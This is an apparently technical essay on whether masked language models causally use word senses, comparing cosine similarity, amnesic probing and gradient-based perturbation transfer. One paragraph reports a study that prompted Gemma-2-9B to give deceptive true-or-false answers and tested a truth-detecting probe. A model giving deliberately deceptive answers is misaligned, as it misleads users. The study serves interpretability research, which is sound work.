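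Something similar could easily happen with "apple", whose vector may carry traces of the surrounding words even if nothing later in the model depends on them. Still, the experiment shows only that the models didn't need tense for their training task. A model can respond to a property that wasn't useful in training, and Ravichander and colleagues didn't test for this by altering the tense information inside the models.

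Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did intervene. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer vectors, removed the directions it relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifiers did barely better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All the figures are percentages:

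| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries with good accuracy, yet removing the information about them did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, and random removal explains only about four of those. In the bottom row, removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage, so an intervention this crude may do harm mainly because it removes so much.

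In these tests BERT could see the word, so it mostly had to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. It fell to 56.2% when they removed the information about phrase ends, and to 57.3% when they removed random directions instead. So BERT does seem to use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess the word. The researchers suggest that an earlier part of the network handles these boundaries. When they kept the word hidden and removed the information about phrase ends at each layer in turn, removing it at layer 6 lowered accuracy most.

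This affects how to read last-layer cosine scores for word senses, because cosine tests also leave the word visible. In a masked language model, the last-layer vector for "square" is used only to predict the word at that position, where the right answer is "square" whatever the sense. The sense of "square" can affect the vectors of other words only through earlier layers. A clear separation of senses in the last layer may therefore be left over from computation in those earlier layers.

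Evidence from a larger and newer model supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than the paper's main claim suggests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give deceptive true-or-false answers about factual statements, and took a probe that earlier researchers had built to detect truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal state into 16,384 simpler components. They then ranked the components twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about two.

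Deleting 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random ones flipped 1%. Tiwari and colleagues had chosen the shared components partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so a larger effect was expected. The probe-only components also affected the answers, and on held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared components and 9% for the probe-only ones. The experiment shows that a component's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

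Of these studies, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) is the closest to word meaning. It examines relations between terms and their broader categories. In four models, a linear method recovered the broader category with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The paper also measures how much the directions found by the method control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the method was often reasonably accurate but found directions with little control over predictions. Qwen may still use these relations but encode them in directions that the method missed.

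### Features that matter more than their size suggests

Ordinary training can also produce the opposite mismatch, in which a network depends on a feature that hardly affects the similarities between its representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to give two answers about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists, and its final layer used the two features in the same way, each to produce one output.

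The easy feature explained over half of the variance in the network's states just before the output, and the hard feature explained only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Anyone judging by the plot would have concluded that the network computed only the easy answer.

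To check that the hard feature mattered, the researchers shifted the network's states along the direction that encoded it. This flipped the hard answer for every input and changed the easy answers only when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer also took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one. This is a milder form of the situation in the table's third row. The variance ratio is about 10 to 1 here and 900 to 1 in the toy model, so cosine would probably pick up some of the hard feature.

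Comparisons between networks were misleading too. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar result when they used cosine distance to measure similarity.

They also found that, among equally difficult features, those present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than those present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. If language models behave in the same way, cosine similarity could understate the distinction between common and rare senses of a word even where the model handles both well. Features that are easier to learn do not always take up more variance. In one type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn.

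Scott and colleagues ran a more closely related experiment, on ambiguous words. They had found that predictions for the two senses differ most after the cosine distance has shrunk, and they also tested whether the late vectors still affect the predictions. They took a vector from one sentence and inserted it at the same position and layer in a sentence with the other sense. In early layers, between 23% and 41% of the model's ten most probable next tokens then matched those for the source sentence, depending on the model and the kind of ambiguity. In late layers, about 95% matched.

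But this swap transfers everything the vector encodes about the source sentence, including its topic and grammar as well as the sense. A late-layer vector also undergoes little further processing, so swapping it is almost certain to transfer the source's predictions. The 95% is therefore weak evidence about sense in particular.

### What similarity is good for

Similarity scores still have advantages. They need only one pass through the model per sentence and no further training, and they help researchers choose which layer to study. Teglia and colleagues' scores pointed to DeBERTa's layer 7, and their shortened model then worked as well as the full one. Anyone planning a more laborious experiment should start with a layer where the senses are far apart.

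A high score can also make use more probable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of use after seeing separation = odds of use before × P(separation | use) / P(separation | no use)

As a hypothetical example, if models separated the senses in 90% of the cases where they used them and in 60% of the cases where they didn't, finding the senses separated would raise the probability that a model uses them from 50% to only 60%. Separation is strong evidence of use only if models rarely separate senses they don't use.

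There is some reason to expect a network to drop a sense it doesn't use. Braun and colleagues asked which networks keep working when small random errors affect their weights. In two-layer linear networks, the expected damage grows with the size of the internal states, so the most robust networks carry nothing irrelevant to the task. In the toy model that ignores the sense, the sense coordinate accounts for nine tenths of each vector's squared length, and a network under pressure to withstand weight errors would drop it. The need to perform well on new data or handle noisy inputs doesn't create the same pressure. A particular language model may not be under this pressure either, and the probes that recovered tense when the task didn't require it show that trained networks do keep some useless information.

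Similarity is better evidence that a model uses a sense when it predicts what the model does. Suppose the model fills nearby blanks with words that fit the wrong sense of "square" in the same sentences where the vector for "square" lies nearest that sense's centroid. A distinction the model doesn't use could not directly produce that pattern. If the pattern were five times as likely when the model uses the distinction as when it doesn't, the odds that it does would rise from 3 to 2 to 15 to 2, or about 88%.

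Even then, the context could cause both errors separately. A misleading word such as "angle" might pull the vector for "square" towards the shape sense and also directly raise the probability of "triangle", without the first effect causing the second. The correlation also can't be assumed. Scott and colleagues cite Capone and colleagues (2024), who found that models' ratings of the similarity between two uses of a word correlated only weakly with the models' own internal similarities.

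A low AUC is harder to interpret than a low probe accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have. But a low AUC doesn't show that the information is missing, because the toy model has the information and still gets an AUC of 0.5. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it.

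### What an intervention must change and hold fixed

To show that a model causally uses a sense, an experiment must change the sense distinction inside the model. The cleanest change replaces one sense with the other. Deleting the distinction is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model does worse without the information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes removing information from modifying it in this way. In the toy model that uses the sense, replacing (0.1, 3) with (−0.1, 3) switches the prediction from "triangle" to "fountain". Setting the first number to 0 makes the two words equally likely.

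Everything else should stay the same, including the input sentence, the model's weights and whatever else the vector encodes, such as tense, topic and position. (Perturbation changes the weights, so whether it can meet this criterion is a separate question.) Keeping the other information in the vector fixed is the hardest part. In CoarseWSD-20, sense and topic are so closely correlated that the direction separating Apple from apples may also separate technology from food. If changing the vector along that direction made "software" less probable after "apple", the cause could be the change in sense or the change in topic. An experimenter could use sentences that pair a sense with an unusual topic, such as one about a computer company's orchard.

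Elazar and colleagues say an intervention should be complete, removing all of the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact. To test selectivity, they gave the part-of-speech labels back to the altered model as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97%, so the removal had destroyed little that the labels couldn't replace. In the same test for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%, a sign that the removal had destroyed other information too.

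The change in output also has to fit the sense. In a real model, a large enough push in almost any direction will change some predictions, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) made this comparison for relations such as the one between a word and its broader category. Random sets of components had less than a tenth of the effect of those chosen with a probe. The paper also tested whether adding the components was sufficient to produce the effect and whether they were necessary for it. Of the models tested, only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects on both tests.

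Changing the sense of "square" should change the relative probabilities of "triangle" and "fountain" but not those of "is" and "was". The part-of-speech experiment produced the right kind of change. After the removal, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final", as expected if it could no longer distinguish grammatical connectors from other words. The experiment on easy and hard features went further by changing each answer without affecting the other.

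A null result supports a narrower conclusion than a positive one. If changing the sense at one layer has no effect, the model may still use the sense at another layer or rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After a positive result, an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the mechanism they found is the only one, because a strong push along one direction can overwhelm other routes by which the sense normally affects the output.

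## How transfer is related mathematically to similarity

Perturbation trains a model to replace a word in one sentence, and transfer is the amount by which this makes the same replacement more likely in another sentence. For a small training step, transfer is a kind of similarity between the two sentences, even though perturbation retrains the model and cosine similarity only compares vectors. Rozner and Shain measure transfer by experiment and don't derive a formula for it, so the derivation below applies standard results about gradient descent to their method.

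Let C be a sentence in which a mask, a placeholder token, hides the word "square". Rozner and Shain train the model to fill the blank with a nonce token, meaning one with no established link to the word it replaces, such as "glam". Let f(C) be the log odds of "glam" against "square" in the blank:

f(C) = log p(glam | C) − log p(square | C)

Perturbation fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, to raise f on one training sentence, T. Transfer is the resulting change in f on a test sentence, E. The gradient of f, written ∇f, is a list with one entry for each of the model's weights, and each entry gives the rate at which f rises as that weight increases. One step of plain gradient descent with step size r adds r∇f(T) to the weights. If the step is small, the change in f(E) is roughly the change in each weight times the rate at which f(E) responds to it, added up over all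 the weights:

transfer from T to E ≈ r ∇f(E) · ∇f(T)

Transfer is therefore positive when the weight changes that favour "glam" in T also favour it in E. It is near zero when f depends on different weights in the two sentences, or when the effects cancel.

### Gradient similarity in earlier work

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, also use the dot product of two inputs' gradients to measure similarity. They derive it by defining two inputs as similar if a training step that changes the output for one also changes it for the other. For outputs with many classes, they suggest using the difference between two classes, as f does with "glam" and "square".

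The dot product is also known as the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how networks change during training, and proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In real networks it changes as the weights change, so the formula for transfer holds only near the weights used to compute the gradients. The kernel can also help find features inside a network. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* uses it to recover known features in toy models.

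Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training a language model on one example affects its predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula for one step as

Δ log p(E) ≈ −r A(E) K(E, T) G(T)

where p(E) covers the whole vocabulary. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls K the similarity, A the normalisation and G the prediction gap. In ordinary training, G is the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. A sentence whose answer the model already predicts well therefore has little influence on other sentences, however similar they are.

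Perturbation removes this complication. The normalisation cancels because f is a difference between two log probabilities. The prediction gap becomes a constant because each training sentence pushes the score of "glam" up and that of "square" down equally hard, whatever their probabilities were. This leaves only the similarity, which is an advantage of training on the log odds because the scores would otherwise partly reflect how predictable the word was in each training sentence.

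### The contribution of the output vectors

The gradient covers every weight in the model, so one can split the dot product into contributions from different sets of weights. The simplest set is the output vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has one, and its score in a sentence is the dot product of its output vector with the final state, the vector at the masked position after the last layer. Writing u for output vectors and h(C) for the final state,

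f(C) = (u_glam − u_square) · h(C)

The gradient of f is h(C) with respect to u_glam and −h(C) with respect to u_square. Each of the two vectors therefore contributes r h(E) · h(T), which makes

output contribution = 2r h(E) · h(T)

Suppose r is 0.1 and the final state for the training sentence is (2, 1). The step adds (0.2, 0.1) to the output vector of "glam" and subtracts it from that of "square". In a test sentence with the final state (2, 0), the score of "glam" rises by 0.4 and the score of "square" falls by 0.4, so f rises by 0.8. With the final state (0, 1), f rises by only 0.2. If each token also has an output bias, the step raises f by a further 2r for every sentence, which doesn't change the order of the sentences by how much f rises.

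The output contribution closely resembles last-layer cosine, but it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the example, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45, a ratio of 2 to 1, while the contributions have a ratio of 4 to 1. Perturbation also masks the word, whereas the cosine test leaves it visible. The model uses the final state at a masked position to guess the missing word, and the plausible guesses depend on the sense ("triangle" in one sentence, "plaza" in another). Masking alone could therefore make the senses easier to separate.

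Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, makes the same split between final states and everything else, and argues that the final states distinguish poorly between examples. The cosine between them averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If all the dot products are positive, the output contribution favours the trained token over all others in every context. This matters less for perturbation, which measures how much f changes rather than which token gains most. A contribution of 0.8 still ranks above one of 0.2, although both are positive. Qwen's cosines also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.32 compared with 0.09 for Pythia.

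### The contribution of the inner weights

Consider a weight matrix W in one of the model's layers. At each position i in the sentence, W multiplies an input vector xᵢ. Let δᵢ be the error signal at that position, meaning the rate at which f changes as each number in Wxᵢ changes. Training computes these signals by working backwards from the output. The gradient of f with respect to W is the sum of δᵢxᵢᵀ over all positions, so the contribution of W to transfer is

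r Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ(E) · xⱼ(T)) (δᵢ(E) · δⱼ(T))

where i runs over the positions in E and j over those in T. The first factor is a similarity of states. The second measures whether f depends on the two products in similar ways. If f doesn't depend on what W computes at some position, the error signal there is zero and the position contributes nothing, however similar the states are.

This is also standard. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses the same product of error and state for a language model's output layer, and Charpiat and colleagues show that gradient similarity compares a network's activations weighted by their effect on the output. Gradient similarity also avoids having to choose a layer, because it adds up the contributions of all layers with weights determined by the network, but the total doesn't show which layer the similarity came from.

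For networks that don't reuse weights, Charpiat and colleagues prove that two inputs with identical gradients must have identical activations wherever the activations affect the output. This doesn't hold for language models because they apply the same matrix at every position, so different combinations of contributions from different positions can add up to the same gradient.

Similarly, the vector that represents a token at the model's input affects f only in sentences that contain the token. If both T and E contain "town", its input vector contributes r times the dot product of the error signals at the two occurrences to transfer. Shared context words can therefore raise transfer directly if f depends on them in similar ways in both sentences.

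### Two models with the same states

Two models can have identical states but different transfer, because error signals depend on later layers. Suppose a matrix takes four numbers as input. The first two are (2, 0) for the shape and (0, 2) for the town space, and the last two are (1, 0) for the past tense and (0, 1) for the present. The matrix feeds two units, which output 0 when their input is negative.

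In the first model, one unit is active for the shape and makes "triangle" more likely, and the other is active for the town space and makes "fountain" more likely. In the second model, one unit is active for the past tense and makes "was" more likely, and the other is active for the present and makes "is" more likely. In both models, f is minus the sum of the two units' outputs, so an active unit has an error signal of −1 and an inactive one has 0. The error similarity is therefore 1 if the same unit is active in both sentences and 0 otherwise.

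After one step with r = 0.1 on a past-tense sentence about the shape, the matrix contributes the following to transfer:

| New sentence | State similarity | Transfer, model using sense | Transfer, model using tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, past | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape, present | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Town space, past | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Town space, present | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, the cosines of the input states are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so cosine similarity separates the senses with an AUC of 1. Transfer gives an AUC of 1 in the model that uses the sense and 0.625 in the one that uses only the tense. Adding the contribution of the output vectors doesn't change either figure.

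The second figure is above chance even though the second model ignores the sense before fine-tuning. Its weights on the two sense numbers start at zero, but their gradients are not zero. In the past-tense unit, the training step changes the weight on the shape number from 0 to −0.2, so the unit then responds differently to the two senses. Fine-tuning makes the model use a distinction that was already present in its states but had no effect on its output.

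The output vectors can produce an even stronger effect. In the earlier toy models with states (±3, ±1), one output layer used the sense and another used only the tense. If those states are the final states at the masked position, training on the past-tense shape sentence contributes 2.0 and 1.6 to new shape sentences, and −1.6 and −2.0 to town sentences. Both models give the same figures because the output contribution depends only on the final states. Transfer through the output vectors would therefore separate the senses perfectly even in the model that used only the tense.

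So the formula supports a weaker claim than that the model causally uses a similarity. Transfer gives more weight to states on which the output depends, which cosine similarity can't do, but it also includes similarities that the model doesn't yet use and could easily learn to. How much each part contributes in a real model has to be measured. Rozner and Shain suggest restricting the updates to particular layers or modules in future work. Freezing the output vectors would remove their contribution, but updates to the inner matrices could still lead the model to use a distinction it had ignored.

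### How AdamW changes the formula

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that this is unrealistic for ordinary training, which uses batches of many examples and usually some form of momentum. Perturbation avoids the batch problem by training on a single sentence, but Rozner and Shain use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

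AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step both come from the same gradient, so the sizes cancel and only the sign is left. Nearly every weight moves up or down by about r, whether its gradient is large or small. The formula becomes

transfer from T to E ≈ r ∇f(E) · sign(∇f(T))

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive this version for the early stages of training with Adam, on which AdamW is based. They also found that fine-tuning with only the signs of the gradients worked about as well as Adam. (AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly too. That changes f(E) by the same amount whichever sentence the model was trained on.)

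In the example, the sign of the training state (2, 1) is (1, 1), so the output contributions change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.2. Using the sign reduces the influence of the few very large dimensions that can distort cosine similarity. A dimension with values 100 times as large as another's contributes 10,000 times as much under plain gradient descent, but 100 times as much under the sign formula, where only its size in the test sentence counts.

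The signs also make transfer asymmetric. Under plain gradient descent, the dot product is the same in both directions, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for one-step influence. If two sentences have final states (4, 1) and (1, −2), and r is again 0.1, plain gradient descent gives an output contribution of 0.4 in both directions. With signs, training on the first sentence changes f on the second by −0.2, while training on the second changes f on the first by 0.6. Rozner and Shain keep the two directions as separate scores when they compute the AUC, so one pair of sentences can supply both a high score and a low one. Averaging the two scores would be reasonable, as Rozner and Shain do for a different analysis in the same paper, but it wouldn't recover the result from the plain dot product. The average here is 0.2 rather than 0.4.

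### Larger and repeated steps

The formula also ignores curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights change, but it can still be a good approximation for small steps. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the first-order estimate with the actual change in loss while training a network to recognise handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978 across training steps and 100 test images. However, their network had 240,000 weights, far fewer than any of the language models here.

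The evidence is more mixed for language models. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned masked language models on 14 tasks. When they phrased a task as filling in a blank, the kernel often described the training well. Their explanation assumes that the pretrained model can nearly solve the task already, so training has little to change. Replacing "square" with "glam" is nearly the opposite case, since the pretrained model gives "glam" a low probability. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the kernel when a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. Perturbation has no such penalty, and the weights stay close only because it takes few steps.

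Rozner and Shain ran the word-sense test on five masked models. They used one gradient step for RoBERTa-large and for GPT-BERT, a model trained on much less text, and three for RoBERTa-base and for the base and large versions of ModernBERT, a newer model. The sign formula is the right first-order approximation for a single step. With three steps, the second and third gradients come from weights that have already changed, and AdamW mixes them with the earlier ones, so the total transfer is no longer a similarity between two fixed gradients.

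The steps may also be too large for the approximation. When Rozner and Shain plotted the transfer between sentences in ModernBERT-large, they capped it at 15 so that each sentence's transfer to itself wouldn't dominate. A rise of 15 in the log odds multiplies the odds of "glam" against "square" by over 3 million. Log odds have no upper limit, so a change this large doesn't prove that curvature matters, but I wouldn't trust the first-order formula there without checking it. One could check it by computing the two gradients before training, applying the formula, and comparing the result with the measured transfer.

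### Sentences that respond to everything

Even when the approximation is accurate, transfer depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on how alike the sentences are. A test sentence with a large gradient therefore responds strongly to training on almost any sentence that raises its log odds. Suppose a same-sense pair has gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, and a different-sense pair has a training gradient of length 1 and a test gradient of length 4 with a cosine of 0.3. Under plain gradient descent with r = 0.1, transfer is 0.08 for the same-sense pair and 0.12 for the different-sense pair. The different-sense pair ranks higher, which lowers the AUC.

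With AdamW, the size of the training sentence's gradient has little effect on the first step, but transfer still depends on the size of the test sentence's gradient. A table of transfer with a row for each training sentence and a column for each test sentence should therefore show vertical stripes. Rozner and Shain found such stripes in untrained models, in a related experiment on the suffix "-er". The pattern was not consistent across seven random initialisations of RoBERTa-large, which suggests that the stripes depended on the random weights rather than on the sentences.

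Charpiat and colleagues correct for gradient size by using the cosine similarity of the two gradients instead of their dot product, so sentences with large gradients have no advantage. The transfer table already contains the measurements needed for this correction. Under plain gradient descent, a sentence's transfer to itself is about r times the squared length of its gradient, so dividing the transfer between two sentences by the square root of the product of their self-transfers approximates the cosine similarity. Under the sign formula, dividing by the test sentence's self-transfer is enough to correct for size.

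## The two methods on the same sentences and models

Rozner and Shain ran both tests on the same sentences from CoarseWSD-20, using five masked language models. These are the AUCs, averaged over the 20 words:

| Model | Perturbation | Best-layer cosine | Last-layer cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
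| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.693 |

Perturbation beats best-layer cosine in three of the five models and last-layer cosine in four. In GPT-BERT, trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter, perturbation matches last-layer cosine and does slightly worse than best-layer cosine.

By both methods, the larger version of each model separates senses better than the smaller one, and GPT-BERT does worst. But the methods rank ModernBERT and RoBERTa in opposite orders, with ModernBERT ahead at both sizes under perturbation and RoBERTa ahead at both sizes under both versions of cosine similarity.

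ModernBERT's vectors probably do contain information about senses, despite their low cosine scores. Philippov and colleagues built a disambiguation system from two copies of ModernBERT-base, one for the word in its context and one for the dictionary definitions. After training, the system scored 90.6 on a fine-grained English test when it used the word's own vectors, and 81.7 when it used one vector for the whole passage. The training may have created some of the separation between senses, but it started from the ordinary ModernBERT.

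### How large the differences are

The table has no error bars, but another result from Rozner and Shain gives a rough idea of the noise. They repeated the ModernBERT-large test with three other nonce tokens. The AUC was 0.865 with "acuity", 0.871 with "glam", 0.883 with "aaaa" and 0.889 with "nonce". The choice of token is arbitrary, and it changed the AUC by up to 0.024.

Perturbation's lead of 0.013 over best-layer cosine with RoBERTa-base and its deficit of 0.021 with GPT-BERT are both smaller than the spread across the four nonce tokens. If the choice of token matters as much in those two models, neither result shows which method is better. With ModernBERT-large, perturbation leads whichever token is used, since even "acuity" scores 0.064 above the best-layer cosine score of 0.801. Perturbation's lead of 0.074 with ModernBERT-base and its deficit of 0.044 with RoBERTa-large are also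 larger than the spread. Perturbation therefore does better with both ModernBERT models, worse with RoBERTa-large, and about the same as cosine with RoBERTa-base and GPT-BERT.

The nonce tokens don't account for a second source of error, the choice of words. With only 20 words, a few unusual ones can shift the average. Suppose the difference between the methods varied from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average difference would then be 0.10/√20, or about 0.022. ModernBERT's leads would be more than three standard errors, RoBERTa-large's deficit two, and RoBERTa-base's lead about half of one. The real standard deviation could be larger or smaller, and anyone with the AUCs for each word could calculate it. An error bar based on the 136,000 scores for pairs of sentences would be far too narrow, because each sentence appears in many pairs.

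The two methods also used the sense labels differently. For each model, Rozner and Shain picked the learning rate and number of training steps that gave the highest AUC on a separate set of labelled sentences. Perturbation trains on one unlabelled sentence at a time, but with settings chosen using labels. Best-layer cosine uses the labels of the test sentences to pick a layer for each word separately. Suppose "bank" scores 0.85 at layer 5 and 0.75 at layer 9, and "mole" scores the reverse. Using the same layer for both words gives an average of 0.80, but picking the better layer for each word gives 0.85.

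A fair comparison with perturbation would use a single cosine layer for each model, chosen on the same separate sentences that Rozner and Shain used to tune perturbation. That layer's score could not be higher than the best-layer score, so the change could only favor perturbation. In RoBERTa-large, it might even remove cosine's lead, because best-layer cosine scores 0.073 above last-layer cosine, and some of that gap comes from picking a layer for each word. Choosing a layer for each word matters less in ModernBERT. ModernBERT-base has 22 layers, but its best-layer score is only 0.017 above its last-layer score. Apparently none of its layers separates the senses well by cosine.

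### Why perturbation has no layer profile

Teglia and colleagues could compare layers because cosine similarity gives a separate score for each one. Perturbation updates all the layers together and gives one score for the whole model, so there is no perturbation score for a single layer, such as layer 7, to compare with its cosine score.

The layer-restricted updates that Rozner and Shain propose would provide such a score. One could freeze everything except layer 7, train on one sentence with "square", measure transfer to the other sentences, and repeat this for each of the remaining layers. Rozner and Shain expect this to allow more precise hypotheses about where a model represents linguistic distinctions.

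In the resulting profile, every layer could have a mediocre AUC even if the whole model has an excellent one. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the transfers from each set of weights add up to the total, but the AUCs do not. Suppose a same-sense pair gets a transfer of 3 from each of two layers. One different-sense pair gets 4 from the first layer and 0 from the second, and another gets 0 and 4. Each layer alone has an AUC of 0.5. Updating both layers gives the same-sense pair 6 and the others 4 each, so the AUC is 1.

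A peak at layer 7 would also mean different things for the two methods. Cosine at layer 7 compares the vectors that the first seven layers produce. Transfer through the weights of layer 7 depends on the vectors that enter the layer and on what later layers do with its output. If cosine peaked at layer 9 and restricted transfer peaked at layer 5, both results could be right.

### A visible word against a hidden one

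The comparison is also uneven because the cosine test leaves the word visible, while perturbation masks it in both training and testing. The methods therefore differ in the model's input as well as in what the researcher measures, and either difference could explain the gap in the scores.

The target word is visible for cosine but masked for perturbation, and it isn't obvious which method benefits. In "They met in the square at noon", the model only has to distinguish between the senses of "square". In "They met in the ___ at noon", "park", "office" and "café" also fit, and the model doesn't have to represent any particular sense of "square". This should help cosine. However, masking makes the last layer predict the word from its context rather than reproduce it, which should help perturbation, especially against last-layer cosine.

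Wang and Zhang found that hiding the word barely changed the average cosine between same-sense uses in BERT. That doesn't show whether hiding it would change an AUC, which also depends on the different-sense pairs. A matched baseline would mask the word in every sentence, read the vector at the mask and compute cosines from those vectors. A word of two tokens would need two masks, and their vectors would be averaged.

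Masking the word would mean choosing the layer again, because a layer that works well when the word is visible could work poorly when it is hidden. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which studies how a model's vectors group by linguistic category, found that whether the groups appear in earlier or later layers depends on whether the vectors are taken from the mask or from the visible word.

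One could also move gradually from one condition to the other. *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering* (2021), which groups verbs by the kind of situation they describe, mixes the two vectors:

v = (1 − α) v_word + α v_mask

Setting α = 0 gives the usual contextual embedding, and α = 1 gives the masked one. Computing the AUC for several values of α would show how much of the gap between cosine and perturbation comes from hiding the word.

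The last layer is the most interesting case, because the output vectors' contribution to transfer is already a similarity between masked last-layer vectors. If the masked last-layer baseline scored about 0.87 in ModernBERT-large, the same as perturbation, then perturbation's lead of 0.102 over ordinary last-layer cosine would come mainly from hiding the word, and the fine-tuning would have added little to the ranking. If the baseline stayed near 0.77, masking alone could not explain the lead. The dot product is worth testing alongside the cosine, since the lengths of the vectors also affect transfer.

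### Three words: "square", "bow" and "chair"

For "square" in ModernBERT-large, perturbation has an AUC of 0.94 and last-layer cosine has an AUC of 0.87. The model's averages for the 20 words are 0.871 and 0.769, so "square" is one of the easier words for both methods. Perturbation's lead is 0.07 for this word, compared with 0.10 on average.

Rozner and Shain plot each method's scores as a grid with a row and a column for each sentence, and the four senses appear as four blocks along the diagonal. The blocks stand out more under perturbation. Rozner and Shain suggest from this that senses may have an even larger causal influence than the similarity of the model's vectors implies, but the grids can't support that comparison because one shows changes in log odds and the other shows cosines, which have no common scale. The AUCs show only that transfer ranks the pairs more accurately than cosine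 similarity does.

The grid for "square" also shows stronger transfer between the shape and the town square than between either of them and the company, a difference that the AUC ignores. Rozner and Shain attribute this to meaning, since the first two share a notion of shape. Grammar could also explain it, because the shape and the town square are both ordinary nouns that follow "a" or "the", whereas the company's name usually stands alone. "Seal" would help to separate these explanations, because its senses include an animal, an emblem, a mechanical part and the singer. The first three are all ordinary nouns but have little in common in meaning. If they show strong transfer to one another and little to the singer, grammar is the better explanation.

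A method can get a lower AUC because it detects related senses. If it gives higher scores to pairs that join the shape and town-square senses of "square", some of those pairs will rank above same-sense pairs with low scores. A method that treated all different senses as equally unlike would avoid this and could get a higher AUC.

"Bow" has three senses in the dataset: the front of a ship, the archer's weapon and the rod used to play a violin. Rozner and Shain observe that the weapon and violin senses seem to interact, and point out that both objects are bow-shaped. This fits the word's history, since the violin bow was named after the weapon, while the ship's bow is a separate word with a different pronunciation. But texts about archery and violins also share words such as "draw" and "string", and the model could be responding to these without connecting the two objects by their shape.

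These observations come from looking at the grids. A proper test would average the transfer between each pair of senses and compare the averages with people's judgements of how related the senses are. Nair and colleagues made the same comparison using BERT's cosines, so their result provides a baseline for perturbation.

The grid for "chair", whose two senses are the seat and the person who leads a meeting or organisation, shows the effect of errors in the dataset. Three sentences at the bottom look out of place, and Rozner and Shain report that they are mislabelled. Such errors are unsurprising because the dataset takes its labels from links in Wikipedia articles.

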